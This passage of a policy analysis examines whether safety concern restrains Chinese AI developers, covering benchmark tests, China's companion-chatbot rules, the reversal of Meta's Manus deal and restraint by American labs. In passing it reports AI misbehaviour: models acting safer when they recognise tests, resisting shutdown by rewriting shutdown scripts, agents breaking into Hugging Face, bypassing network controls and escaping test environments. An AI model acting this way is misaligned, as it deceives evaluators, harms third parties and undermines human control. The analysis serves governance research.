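Many of the benchmarks are public, so a model may have seen the questions in training. A developer can also train it to refuse that style of question. Concordia checked for contamination in its DeepSeek assessment and found little outright use of shortcuts, but it noticed a tendency to search directly for answers or exploit weaknesses in the test environment. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* deals with the first problem by keeping its questions private. A developer whose models improved only on public tests would probably have been training for those tests.

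It is harder to stop models from recognising a test, because they can do so even when the questions are private. CAICT's January report mentions research in which reasoning models behaved more safely during tests than they otherwise would. As models get better at noticing tests, their safety scores could rise every year even if they treat real users the same way.

For open-weight models, it also matters which version the testers use. A good score with guardrails describes only DeepSeek's own service under favorable conditions. A score for the bare model under jailbreaks is closer to what a criminal would get, but it still overstates the model's safety if the criminal can retrain the weights, as Anthropic's researchers did with GLM-5.3. A lack of dangerous knowledge is the one safeguard that nobody can easily remove. If a developer followed TC260's advice to keep sensitive weapons material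 out of training data, its model would do poorly on weapons questions even after somebody removed its refusals. Concordia's results give little sign of this in biology, where DeepSeek's model beat human baselines on some tests and might help with laboratory problems relevant to both medicine and weapons.

### Why would a developer improve its safeguards?

Even a real improvement may not come from concern about safety. Foreign customers want a model that resists manipulation, because an agent that obeys instructions hidden in an email can leak their data. Chinese developers can also copy safety training methods published by Western laboratories with little effort and without thinking much about their purpose. Since 2023 they have had to train their models to refuse forbidden political questions, so they already have staff and tools that let them add other refusals more easily.

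All of these motives would lead to better refusals, which is roughly what Concordia found in early 2026. Improved misuse safeguards are therefore a weak sign of constraint, similar to the 50–40 example.

Progress on loss of control would be harder to attribute to commercial pressure, at least for behaviours few customers check, such as whether a model rewrites its own shutdown script. DeepSeek's current figure for this is 40% without guardrails. If the company brought that close to zero in its next model, and the model did equally well in tests it couldn't recognise as tests, commercial pressure would be a poor explanation.

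## What was visible when AI was restrained in other cases?

The known cases of restraint usually came to light because someone outside the AI company noticed a loss or an accident. For example, users lost a chatbot they liked, an American buyer had to give up a start-up, or another company reported a break-in. When a laboratory quietly drops a training run, nobody outside it sees a comparable loss or accident.

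The Chinese cases below had little to do with severe risks, so they are hardly evidence that safety concern restrains Chinese developers. But they show how much an outsider can see when Beijing holds AI back. In the American cases, developers gave safety reasons or reportedly had them.

### How AI companions disappeared from Doubao and Qwen

On 27 December 2025 the CAC published a draft regulation on chatbots that imitate people, and invited comments until 25 January. The draft would require companies to remind users to take a break after two hours, and to have a human take over if a user announced plans for suicide. The CAC also wrote that regulation should prevent "abuse and loss of control", using the same word for loss of control, *shikong*, that Xi used in July. In a regulation on companion chatbots, the word is very unlikely to refer to AI systems escaping their developers' control.

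The CAC and four other bodies issued the final version on 10 April 2026, to take effect on 15 July. AI Safety in China noted that this version was easier for industry to follow. It covered only services with "continuous emotional interaction" and no longer required a human to take over in a crisis. But it banned virtual partners and relatives for minors. It also added fines of up to 200,000 yuan (about $30,000), which the draft lacked, according to Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026).

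Tencent removed custom personas from its Yuanbao chatbot on 30 June, according to Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* (2026). On 3 July ByteDance told Doubao users that their custom agents would go offline on 15 July. Alibaba sent Qwen users a similar notice the next morning. Wency Chen's *Are we human?* (2026) reports that Alibaba planned to disable human-like and user-created agents on 10 July and its other agent functions on 15 July.

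The change was easy to notice because Doubao had about 345 million monthly users in March and Qwen had about 166 million. Some users uninstalled the apps in protest, and others tried to recreate their AI companions by uploading old chats elsewhere. One woman had exchanged about 700,000 words with her AI boyfriend over two years, according to Fu's *'I still miss him'* (2026).

The companies were much less open about the cause. ByteDance blamed "product function adjustments" in its notice, and neither company answered questions for Caixin's *Alibaba, ByteDance Pull Persona Chatbots as China Tightens AI Rules* (2026). *ByteDance, Alibaba Rile Users With End to Human-Like AI Agent Features* (Lv, 2026) reports that both cited uncertainty about the new rules, because officials had not yet published detailed standards. An internet commentator quoted in Ma and Zhang's *Chinese LLMs Doubao, Qwen to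 shut down personalized AI agents* (2026) suggested that the companies wanted to spend less on a business with limited commercial prospects.

That may have played a part, but three rivals are unlikely to lose interest in the same product within about two weeks. Two of them also set their deadline for the day the regulation took effect. The dates are therefore better evidence of the cause than the companies' statements to their users.

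Regulators could suspend a service as well as fine its provider, and app stores had to check that apps had completed the required safety assessment and could remove those that hadn't. Removal would be a disaster for an app with hundreds of millions of users, while a $30,000 fine is trivial for ByteDance, so the fines can't have been the main threat. An outsider who judged the regulation by its fines would have badly underestimated its effect.

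An outsider who counted only the closures would have overestimated the restraint on AI companions. ByteDance directed Doubao's users to Maoxiang, its separate companion app, and smaller companion apps kept running. Angela Zhang, a law professor quoted by Fu, doubts that the regulation will slow the development of AI companions much.

### How officials softened the 2023 rules

The CAC had also softened its rules on generative AI between the draft of 11 April 2023 and the final version of 13 July. The accounting firm PwC noted that officials had removed the fines and the power to terminate a service. Under the final version, where existing laws set no penalty, officials would first tell a company to correct the problem, and would suspend its service only if it refused or the violation was serious. They also added articles encouraging innovation and international exchange.

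Anyone could compare the two texts to see what had changed, but the reasons were much harder to find. PwC says officials took in comments from various quarters, but doesn't say whose comments mattered. According to the official text, the CAC had approved the measures at an internal meeting on 23 May, 51 days before it published them. Other ministries also had to agree, so the wording may have changed after that. Still, for up to seven weeks a well-connected company could have known roughly what was coming while outsiders were still discussing the April draft.

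Anyone who relied on that draft would have expected Beijing to treat developers more severely than it did. Relying on October's export proposal or the mandatory standard on agent safety could lead to the same mistake. Even softened rules can cause long delays, though, as in 2023, when developers waited months for approval.

### The reversal of Meta's purchase of Manus

Manus makes an AI agent that runs on Western companies' models. Its sale to Meta raised the question of who would own Chinese technology and talent, and the public record gives no sign that officials considered the agent dangerous. The account in Business Standard's *China orders Meta to unwind $2 billion acquisition of AI startup Manus* covers the main events up to April:

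- In July 2025 Manus closed its offices in China. It then moved to Singapore without asking Chinese regulators for approval.
- In December Meta bought it for more than $2 billion.
- In January 2026 the Commerce Ministry announced an investigation.
- In March regulators summoned the two founders to Beijing, and later barred them from leaving the country.
- On 27 April the National Development and Reform Commission ordered the parties to undo the deal.

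Meta had cut its operational and data-sharing ties with Manus by June, according to Lee's *Meta unwinds Manus AI deal after China order, signaling tighter global scrutiny* (2026). Former investors, including Tencent, then bought the company back for $2 billion, as Caixin's *Manus Cuts Ties With Meta as Tencent Emerges as Top Backer* (2026) reported in August.

The government announced the investigation and the order, but the exit bans are known only from unnamed sources. According to Crellin's *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (2026), the order was a single line and didn't name Meta. Outsiders also relied on a leak for the motive. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that Beijing wanted to deter similar deals and gain leverage before Xi's summit with President Trump, according to The Decoder's *China blocks Meta's $2 billion acquisition of AI startup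 Manus*.

Meta's involvement made the case much easier to follow, because a large American company had to explain what was happening to its purchase. Manus also had to inform its users. It told some of them that it would delete data they had created since the acquisition and that they would lose access to their accounts for about two days, according to China Daily's *Manus to continue independent operation after acquisition falls through* (2026). If regulators had privately told the founders in 2025 not to sell, there would have been no deal to reverse and probably no news coverage.

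### Three decisions by American developers

Anthropic announced that it was limiting Claude Mythos Preview to vetted organisations because of the model's hacking skills. At least one outside group, the American organisation METR, which measures what AI systems can do, evaluated an early version in March and added the result to its public chart, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, on 8 May.

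The government did not require Anthropic to restrict the model. Later, in June, President Trump signed an executive order that asked major developers to submit new models for review 30 days before release, but the review is voluntary. The deadline for finalising the details passed on 1 August without a public announcement, according to AFP's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026).

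Anthropic may also have had a commercial reason. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that revenue and usage grew about 80-fold on an annualised basis in the first quarter, when the company had planned capacity for tenfold growth (Clubic, *'It surprised us'*). A company that short of computing power might limit access to a large new model even without safety concerns.

OpenAI's pause in August followed the July break-in at Hugging Face. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, and four days later OpenAI found that its own agents had probably carried it out. On 18 August OpenAI said it had paused part of its reinforcement-learning training, which has a model practise tasks and strengthens behaviour that earns a reward. The pause lasted two weeks and affected work to prepare its latest models for deployment, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.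 OpenAI wrote in *Path to Astra* that it kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August.

The pressure on OpenAI was obvious because the victim had already made the attack public. Outsiders didn't know about the pause until OpenAI described it, up to four weeks after it began. GPT-6 Astra started reaching customers on 3 September, and nobody outside the company could have told from that date whether the release was late.

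The public learned from The Wall Street Journal on 28 September that OpenAI had decided to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra. Reuters summarised the report in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports*. OpenAI had planned a public release in October, but in internal tests the model did not reliably stay within what it was authorised to do.

By then OpenAI had other reasons to be careful. Axios reported that Senator Josh Hawley had opened an inquiry into the Hugging Face attack. On 20 September an agent in training had got around network controls and contacted an outside chatbot, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*. Another public accident could have harmed OpenAI more than a missed launch. Gray Swan tested GPT-6.2 Astra later in the year, so OpenAI seems to have given up one version and not the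 whole line.

### The cases compared

| Case | Rule or statement | Product or run affected | Cost | Delay before outsiders knew | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI companions | Regulation issued in April 2026 | Custom personas in Doubao, Qwen and Yuanbao | A popular feature, though Maoxiang stayed open | None, as the draft came out 200 days before the rule took effect | CAC draft, Chen |
| Generative AI rules | Draft of April 2023, softened by July | Public chatbots and similar services | Months of waiting for approval | Up to 51 days for the final text | Official text, PwC |
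| Manus | One-line order in April 2026 | Its sale to Meta | A deal worth over $2 billion | Days for the investigation, with exit bans known only through leaks | Business Standard |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic's announcement | General release of the model | Sales to customers it had not vetted | Little or none | Anthropic |
| OpenAI's training pause | Statement of 18 August 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models | Two weeks, and longer for the largest run | Up to four weeks | Axios, OpenAI |
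| GPT-6.1 Astra | Press report of 28 September 2026 | Public release planned for October | Apparently one version of the model | Unclear, because the date of the decision is not public | Reuters |

### Which restraint does China normally make public?

Restraint in China is usually public when it is a general rule for consumer services. The CAC published drafts of both regulations described here, and companies need to know the final text to follow it. According to Latham & Watkins, the regulation on AI companions also requires companies to tell users, in advance if possible, when withdrawing a service.

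Decisions about a single company are harder to see. Beijing announced the Manus order, but the names of services that fail the filing process and the results of export licence applications remain private. Z.ai's delay of GLM-5.3 became public because the company chose to explain it. If a regulator had privately asked for the delay, Z.ai could have given the same explanation without mentioning the request.

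Private guidance usually becomes known through the press, if at all. IBTimes UK's *How China Stopped Meta's $2B+ Manus AI Deal* relays a report that Beijing had told Moonshot, StepFun and ByteDance to get government approval before accepting American investment. The account is second-hand, so the exact instruction is uncertain. The press also reported the Commerce Ministry's talks with companies about export limits before October's draft appeared.

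Foreign journalists had people to ask in both cases because foreigners had money or access at stake. They would have a much harder time finding out if an official told DeepSeek to remove virus research from its training data. A listed company such as Z.ai might have to tell shareholders if it cancelled an important model, but a privately held laboratory could say nothing.

### Restraint that never became known

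Observers can study only the cases of restraint that became known, and these may differ from the rest. Suppose that in one year companies withdraw ten launched products and abandon ten training runs, all for safety reasons. The public hears about all ten withdrawals but only one of the abandoned runs. From these 11 cases, an observer might conclude that companies rarely stop a model during training, although they did so in half of all 20 cases.

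Companies also choose when to disclose their restraint. According to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns*, Mark Zuckerberg in September cited Meta's delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns while implying that the industry did not need a general slowdown. A Chinese executive might mention a similar delay to impress a regulator or a foreign customer, but keep quiet about one that made the company's models look unsafe or its engineers look slow.

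Some of the missing cases may come out years later, when employees leave or companies end up in court. If several abandoned training runs at Chinese laboratories in 2026 came to light this way, an observer could compare them with what was public at the time and estimate how much she had missed.

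## What does a missing sign show?

A missing sign is evidence that safety concern isn't constraining Chinese developers, but often weaker evidence than it first seems. Some signs never become public, and several can be missing for the same reason. It is even weaker evidence about what officials believe, because a government can worry about AI and still have nobody able to act on that.

### How much should the estimate fall?

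The earlier example began with a 20% chance that safety concern constrains developers. The sign had a 60% chance of appearing if concern does constrain them and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and the observer heard about every sign. Suppose instead that only half of all signs become public. Her chance of seeing this one falls to 30% if concern constrains developers and 5% if it doesn't.

Among 100 possible Chinas, she would see the sign in 6 of the 20 constrained and 4 of the 80 unconstrained ones. If she sees it, her estimate still rises to 60%. If she doesn't, 14 of the remaining 90 are constrained, so her estimate falls to about 16%. It would fall to 10% if every sign became public.

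This assumes that secrecy hides signs equally often in a constrained China and an unconstrained one, which may be wrong. A company that delays a model to attract attention will publicize the delay, while one that delays it because of an alarming test result may keep quiet. Suppose the public hears about only a quarter of the signs in a constrained China but all of them in an unconstrained one. The chance of seeing the sign is then 15% in a constrained China and 10% in an unconstrained one. Seeing it would raise her estimate only to 27%, and not seeing it would lower her estimate only to 19%.

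Several missing signs can also share one cause, in which case counting them separately overstates the evidence. If three independent signs of the half-public kind were all missing, her estimate should fall from 20% to 9%. But a mandatory dangerous-capability test, an order against publishing a dangerous model's weights, and a domestic testing role for CnAISDA all require an institution that can judge how dangerous a model is and get somebody to act on the result. If China has no such institution, that alone would explain all three absences. In the extreme case, where the three signs always appear together or not at all and also become public together, three absences are no more evidence than one, and her estimate should fall only to 16%.

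Other signs don't depend on that institution. Running a compute licence takes little technical skill, because officials only have to compare a number with a limit, and a company can publish a safety framework without any agency's help. If those signs are missing too, she has some separate evidence and can lower her estimate further.

### What each explanation predicts

There are at least six plausible explanations for a missing sign, and more than one may be true.

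| Explanation | What it predicts next | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Officials are not much concerned | Growth wins whenever safety would be expensive | A regulator delays a profitable model because of a severe risk |
| They think the danger is distant | Monitoring and research now, binding rules after worse test results or accidents | Officials call the danger present but still require nothing |
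| They act in private | Leaks, unexplained delays, and published models that lack certain dangerous skills | Models keep appearing on schedule, and their dangerous skills grow as fast as their other skills |
| Their agencies lack authority or skill | Drafts stall until leaders put one body in charge | A body with both skill and authority sees a dangerous result and does nothing |
| They use instruments that foreign analysts don't count | Mandatory standards, changes to filing, or pressure from state shareholders alter products | The instruments take effect and companies change nothing |
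| Scarce computing power keeps developers below any safety limit | Limits begin to matter as chips become plentiful | Developers train much larger models and still meet no limit |

An outsider would have missed a constraint only if the state had acted privately or used instruments the outsider didn't count. In the other four cases, the state's safety concern isn't holding developers back, even if some officials are sincerely worried.

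### Are officials unconcerned?

Singer, Elmgren and Guest wrote in AI Frontiers in 2025 that frontier safety was a secondary priority in China, behind AI development and economic growth. They based this partly on China's growing diplomatic effort to spread AI to other countries. Chan (2026) told a US House committee in April that Chinese policymakers are aiming for a general-purpose technology that makes factories, hospitals and government offices work better, rather than artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly an AI that can do most things people can. Someone with that goal may not think much about a system that escapes human control.

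Accounts from visitors to Shanghai in July 2026 mostly support this. According to Alvin Graylin and colleagues, contacts close to the regulators told Graylin that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. They paid comparatively little attention to misuse involving biological or chemical weapons. Graylin concluded that the authorities were unlikely to support proposals about loss of control, and more likely to support ones about stopping criminals and terrorists.

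There is some evidence that the Chinese government is not indifferent to safety, even if safety is a secondary priority. Channel NewsAsia's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that an expert commentary on the CAC's website said TC260's principle of preventing loss of control was meant to guard against risks to human survival. In November 2025, a central government white paper on arms control called the risks of combining AI with dual-use chemicals "increasingly prominent". But AI Safety in China noted that the paper's sections on biological, nuclear and cyber threats did not mention AI, and that the government may have singled out chemicals to advertise a workshop it had just helped to run.

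Experts have gone much further than officials. That same month, a committee of the World Internet Conference, which the CAC organises, proposed international emergency procedures, including suspending risky experiments and halting the deployment of models. About 40 Chinese and foreign experts contributed. The official summaries of the conference's main sessions hardly mentioned AI and did not mention AI safety. Xi's speech the following July suggests that the subject has since become a higher priority, so indifference was a better explanation in 2025 than it is now. It still explains fairly well why concern about loss of control has burdened developers so little.

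### Do they think the danger is distant?

CAICT, the industry ministry's research academy, published a 58-page report on AI safety on 24 November 2025. It ranked risks by severity, likelihood and the maturity of the technology. CAICT rated loss of control from AGI a "medium-low priority" because it considered the possible harm very severe, but the technology immature and the event unlikely in the near term.

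CAICT gave medium priority to data leaks from chatbots in certain industries, which it considered less severe but likely, and ranked them above the loss of human control over AI. Ranking by expected harm could reverse that order. To use invented numbers, if a leak were certain and did one unit of harm, while loss of control had a one-in-a-thousand chance of doing a million units, the expected harm from loss of control would be a thousand times larger. CAICT's ranking makes more sense as a list of what to work on first, since officials can already do something about leaks.

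The ranking also seems to match what CAICT measured. CAICT's safety benchmark once covered topics such as an AI's "appeal for power", but ChinAI notes that the early 2025 results covered only hallucinations. The report does call for long-term monitoring and technical preparation for loss of control. Someone who thought the danger was real but distant would recommend the same.

The ranking can explain only so much, because CAICT advises one ministry and does not speak for Xi or the CAC. The report is also a year old and came out before the 2026 incidents in which models from OpenAI and Moonshot got out of their test environments. In September, TC260 and the CAC both said that current models do this. If officials now believe that, we can no longer explain the lack of a compulsory test by saying they see the risk as distant. They may need more time, since drafting a mandatory standard takes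 longer than three months. That explanation will look much weaker if the standard on agents comes out without any test for loss of control.

Even an official who thinks the danger is distant has a reason to prepare. In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) argues that governments could lose the ability to restrain AI without knowing when it happened. Chips spread, better training methods reduce the number of chips developers need, and somebody may release a catastrophically dangerous model. The possibility of such a release matters especially in China, where developers publish so many model weights. Barnett recommends acting early because preserving the ability to restrain AI requires relatively little today.

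A government can prepare for dangerous AI by creating a legal power to stop it. In late 2025 Zhou Hui, the legal scholar behind one of the draft AI laws, proposed letting the State Council suspend the development or deployment of specific high-risk AI technologies under strict conditions. This power would restrict nobody until officials used it, so concern for growth is a poor reason to refuse it. A government that took a distant danger seriously would probably want it. But Zhou admits that China's legal scholars disagree on whether the country needs a comprehensive AI law, and this disagreement may be enough to explain the delay.

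### Are the agencies too weak?

The people in China who know how to test a frontier model have no power to stop its release, and they don't work for the officials who do. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities of the Coming U.S.-China AI* calls this the "expertise-authority gap" and finds that Beijing has no body with clear authority to evaluate the risks of frontier AI. The CAC can block a chatbot, but its director is also a deputy head of the Party's Propaganda Department, which helps explain why the agency focuses so much on content. The Foreign Ministry represents China in talks about AI but lacks the technical staff and the rank to direct other ministries. The Commerce Ministry controls exports, though the state planning agency can overrule it in sensitive cases.

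Information may reach China's leaders more easily than this suggests. Cai Qi, Xi's chief of staff and one of the seven most senior leaders, sits above the CAC, so Asia Society expects the CAC's warnings about AI to reach the top quickly. It is harder to find someone who can tell the leaders whether a particular model is dangerous enough to justify a warning.

Paul Triolo, who wrote part of the Shanghai reports by Graylin and colleagues, doesn't see the division as a weakness. He thinks foreigners who kept asking where China's AI safety institute was may have been asking the wrong question. He describes a network in which Shanghai AI Laboratory builds the tests and institutes in Beijing work out which risks to test for. In his view, China has largely settled the debate about whether frontier AI needs dedicated safety institutions. Graylin, who visited the same conference, gave a much gloomier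 account. They may both be right, since safety institutes can pay more attention to loss of control while the companies that build the models largely ignore it. The companies matter more to whether safety concern restrains frontier AI.

Weak agencies explain the missing state tests quite well, but they are probably not the whole explanation. The leadership partly chose this arrangement. Asia Society says that Xi has balanced responsibilities among senior leaders and has not put all of AI under one chain of command. Chinese ministries can also move together when something matters enough. In 2023, the CAC and six other bodies took about three months to turn draft rules on generative AI into a final text. If they have not done the same for dangerous capabilities, low priority is probably part of the reason.

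The other problem is that companies can restrain themselves without an agency. The United States has much the same gap. Its testing centre, CAISI, has the expertise but can't refuse a release, and officials reportedly told it in June to pause publication of its evaluations. Even so, American developers held back some models that year. So a missing regulator can't explain why Alibaba or DeepSeek would not publish its own safety framework.

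### Could the restraint be private?

Chinese officials discuss AI with companies in private. In July, heads of Chinese laboratories told Graylin and colleagues that they faced no government pressure to close their models' weights, even though officials had reportedly been discussing limits on foreign access with major technology companies. Graylin suggests that the laboratories had not yet heard about the policy, that officials disagreed about it, or that the restrictions were narrower than a general move to closed weights. A laboratory's denial therefore doesn't prove that no restrictions are under discussion.

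Officials may also be more worried in private than in public. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Ahead of Beijing* describes an April 2026 visit to Shanghai and Beijing in which Americans discussed loss of control with their hosts and found common ground. But hosts who agree to spend a week on loss of control are probably more worried about it than most, and their agreement in a meeting isn't evidence that any developer has changed a model.

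Private restraint is also harder to hide in China than in countries whose best models stay closed. If officials had secretly told developers to leave out attack skills or knowledge of dangerous viruses, testers should find gaps in the published weights. But they found strong attack skills in GLM-5.3, and DeepSeek's latest model beat human baselines on some biology tests. So any secret order either allowed those abilities or applied only to models that outsiders haven't seen.

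The claim of private restraint is worthless if nothing could count against it. If someone takes a late model as proof of caution, and explains an on-time model by saying that the caution is secret, then neither outcome is evidence for the claim. In the calculation, if every sign were secret, an observer would have no chance of seeing one whether or not safety concern was restraining Chinese AI. Her estimate would stay at 20%, because secrecy can keep it from falling but gives no reason to raise it. Anyone who thinks hidden restraint is more likely than that needs positive evidence, such as a leak, a former employee's account or an odd gap in a model's abilities, and should also say how long they are prepared to wait for it.

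### Are analysts looking for the wrong instruments?

Foreign analysts tend to look for the measures their own countries use, such as a government testing institute or a company policy with capability thresholds. If they treat these as the only possible signs, they will judge China's restraint inadequate even if Beijing restrains its developers in some other way.

A state shareholder could ask a company to delay a model without any rule or announcement, and an outsider who searched only the CAC's regulations would miss the request. The state already owns part of DeepSeek. Central and local governments want shares in AI start-ups, according to Graylin and colleagues, though companies that plan to expand abroad often resist because state ownership can hurt them there.

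A sign could also appear in how Beijing judges its own officials, where few foreign analysts would think to look. The leaders of cities and provinces give AI companies office space, computing resources and access to decision-makers. Graylin found that their superiors assess them on jobs, business and tax growth, innovation, and social stability. A serious AI accident might count against local leaders under social stability, but helping companies grow improves their record on the other three. If Beijing separately assessed them on preventing AI accidents, they would have a strong personal reason to ask what a laboratory was about to release.

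Kristy Loke, who also contributed to the Shanghai reports, expects China to govern open models with measures such as risk tiers, testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards. She says the State Council has told regulators to act narrowly and avoid discouraging well-meant innovation. That would produce many small restrictions and few dramatic ones, so an analyst looking only for a ban could miss the small ones.

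Counting every Chinese rule about AI as a safety measure would be an equally serious mistake. On present evidence, these rules have clearly changed chatbots' political answers, but it is much harder to find a frontier model that they have made safer from loss of control.

### Scarce computing power

A safety limit set in FLOP might make no difference yet, because the largest known Chinese training runs are well below the 10^26 figure in the draft export rules. Graylin and colleagues report that Huawei's chips are about two generations behind the leading ones and that Chinese laboratories still do most frontier training on American-designed hardware, which they access through partners abroad. Officials may therefore see little point in a domestic compute threshold. But this explains only why that threshold is missing. A limit based on dangerous capabilities could have made a difference in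 2026, because GLM-5.3 was already good enough at cyberattacks for its developer to delay releasing the weights.

### MIRI's hopeful reading

MIRI reads the record as evidence that China wants to coordinate with other countries on AI. Its memo, updated on 13 October, traces this willingness back to at least 2017, and the most recent item is TC260's September warning about self-improving AI. The memo also quotes a president, a premier, a vice-premier and several of China's best-known scientists. In 2023 China's ambassador to the United Nations told the Security Council that people must be able "to press the stop button at critical moments". It would be surprising if so many people had said such things for so long and none of them meant it.

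The best version of this reading also explains why so few signs have appeared inside China. A country that slows down alone may lose its position and still face the danger, because others will build the dangerous system anyway. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) argues that self-interest could still lead countries to a mutual moratorium on superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people at nearly all economically useful work. This depends mainly on how bad each country thinks losing control would be. The worse it seems, the better stopping together looks compared with racing. On this view, Beijing may be quite worried but waiting for a deal, so Chinese developers would look unconstrained now even if their government were ready to restrain them under one.

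This position is coherent, and some evidence supports it. Several people Graylin met in Shanghai said, unprompted, that they favoured an international standard for safety evaluation, modelled on the work of the International Atomic Energy Agency. Many were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would keep its side of an agreement. That doubt would give even a government worried about safety a reason to wait.

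However, a government waiting for a deal would probably ask for mutual limits. Graylin ranked what his Chinese contacts wanted from the United States by how often and how strongly they raised it. Removal from American sanctions and export-control lists came first. The others were access to advanced chip manufacturing in Taiwan, joint investment, and mutual restraint in commercial competition. None was a limit on AI development. His contacts did not all speak for the government, but if Beijing badly wanted such a limit, at least some would probably have mentioned it.

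The reaction to American calls for a slowdown in September was not encouraging either. China Daily, a state newspaper, called them a "coordinated play" to preserve American dominance, and the Global Times wrote of a "Cold War playbook", according to Channel NewsAsia. Both also complained that the Americans were leaving China out. China Daily wrote that "a global AI-safety framework that excludes China is not quite global". A government that wanted to join would make the same complaint, so the editorials don't refute MIRI, but objecting to being left out is not the same as offering to slow down.

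The people MIRI quotes also differ in how much power they have to restrain AI development. Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, signed a call to pause giant AI experiments, but he can't pause one at Alibaba. Ding Xuexiang, the vice-premier who warned about reckless competition, has far more power, but he also oversees innovation and economic planning, which gives him strong reasons to keep AI development moving.

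In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, MIRI researchers Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) set out what such a treaty would need and conclude that the political will for one does not yet exist. They don't blame China in particular, and the obstacle could just as well be in Washington.

If Beijing is waiting for others to move, Chinese developers probably aren't holding back yet. The most useful test of MIRI's reading would be for the United States to offer a limit that both countries could verify. If Beijing refused, or would discuss only chips and sanctions, MIRI's reading would lose most of its support. Accepting inspections of its own laboratories would be much stronger evidence for that reading than any number of speeches.
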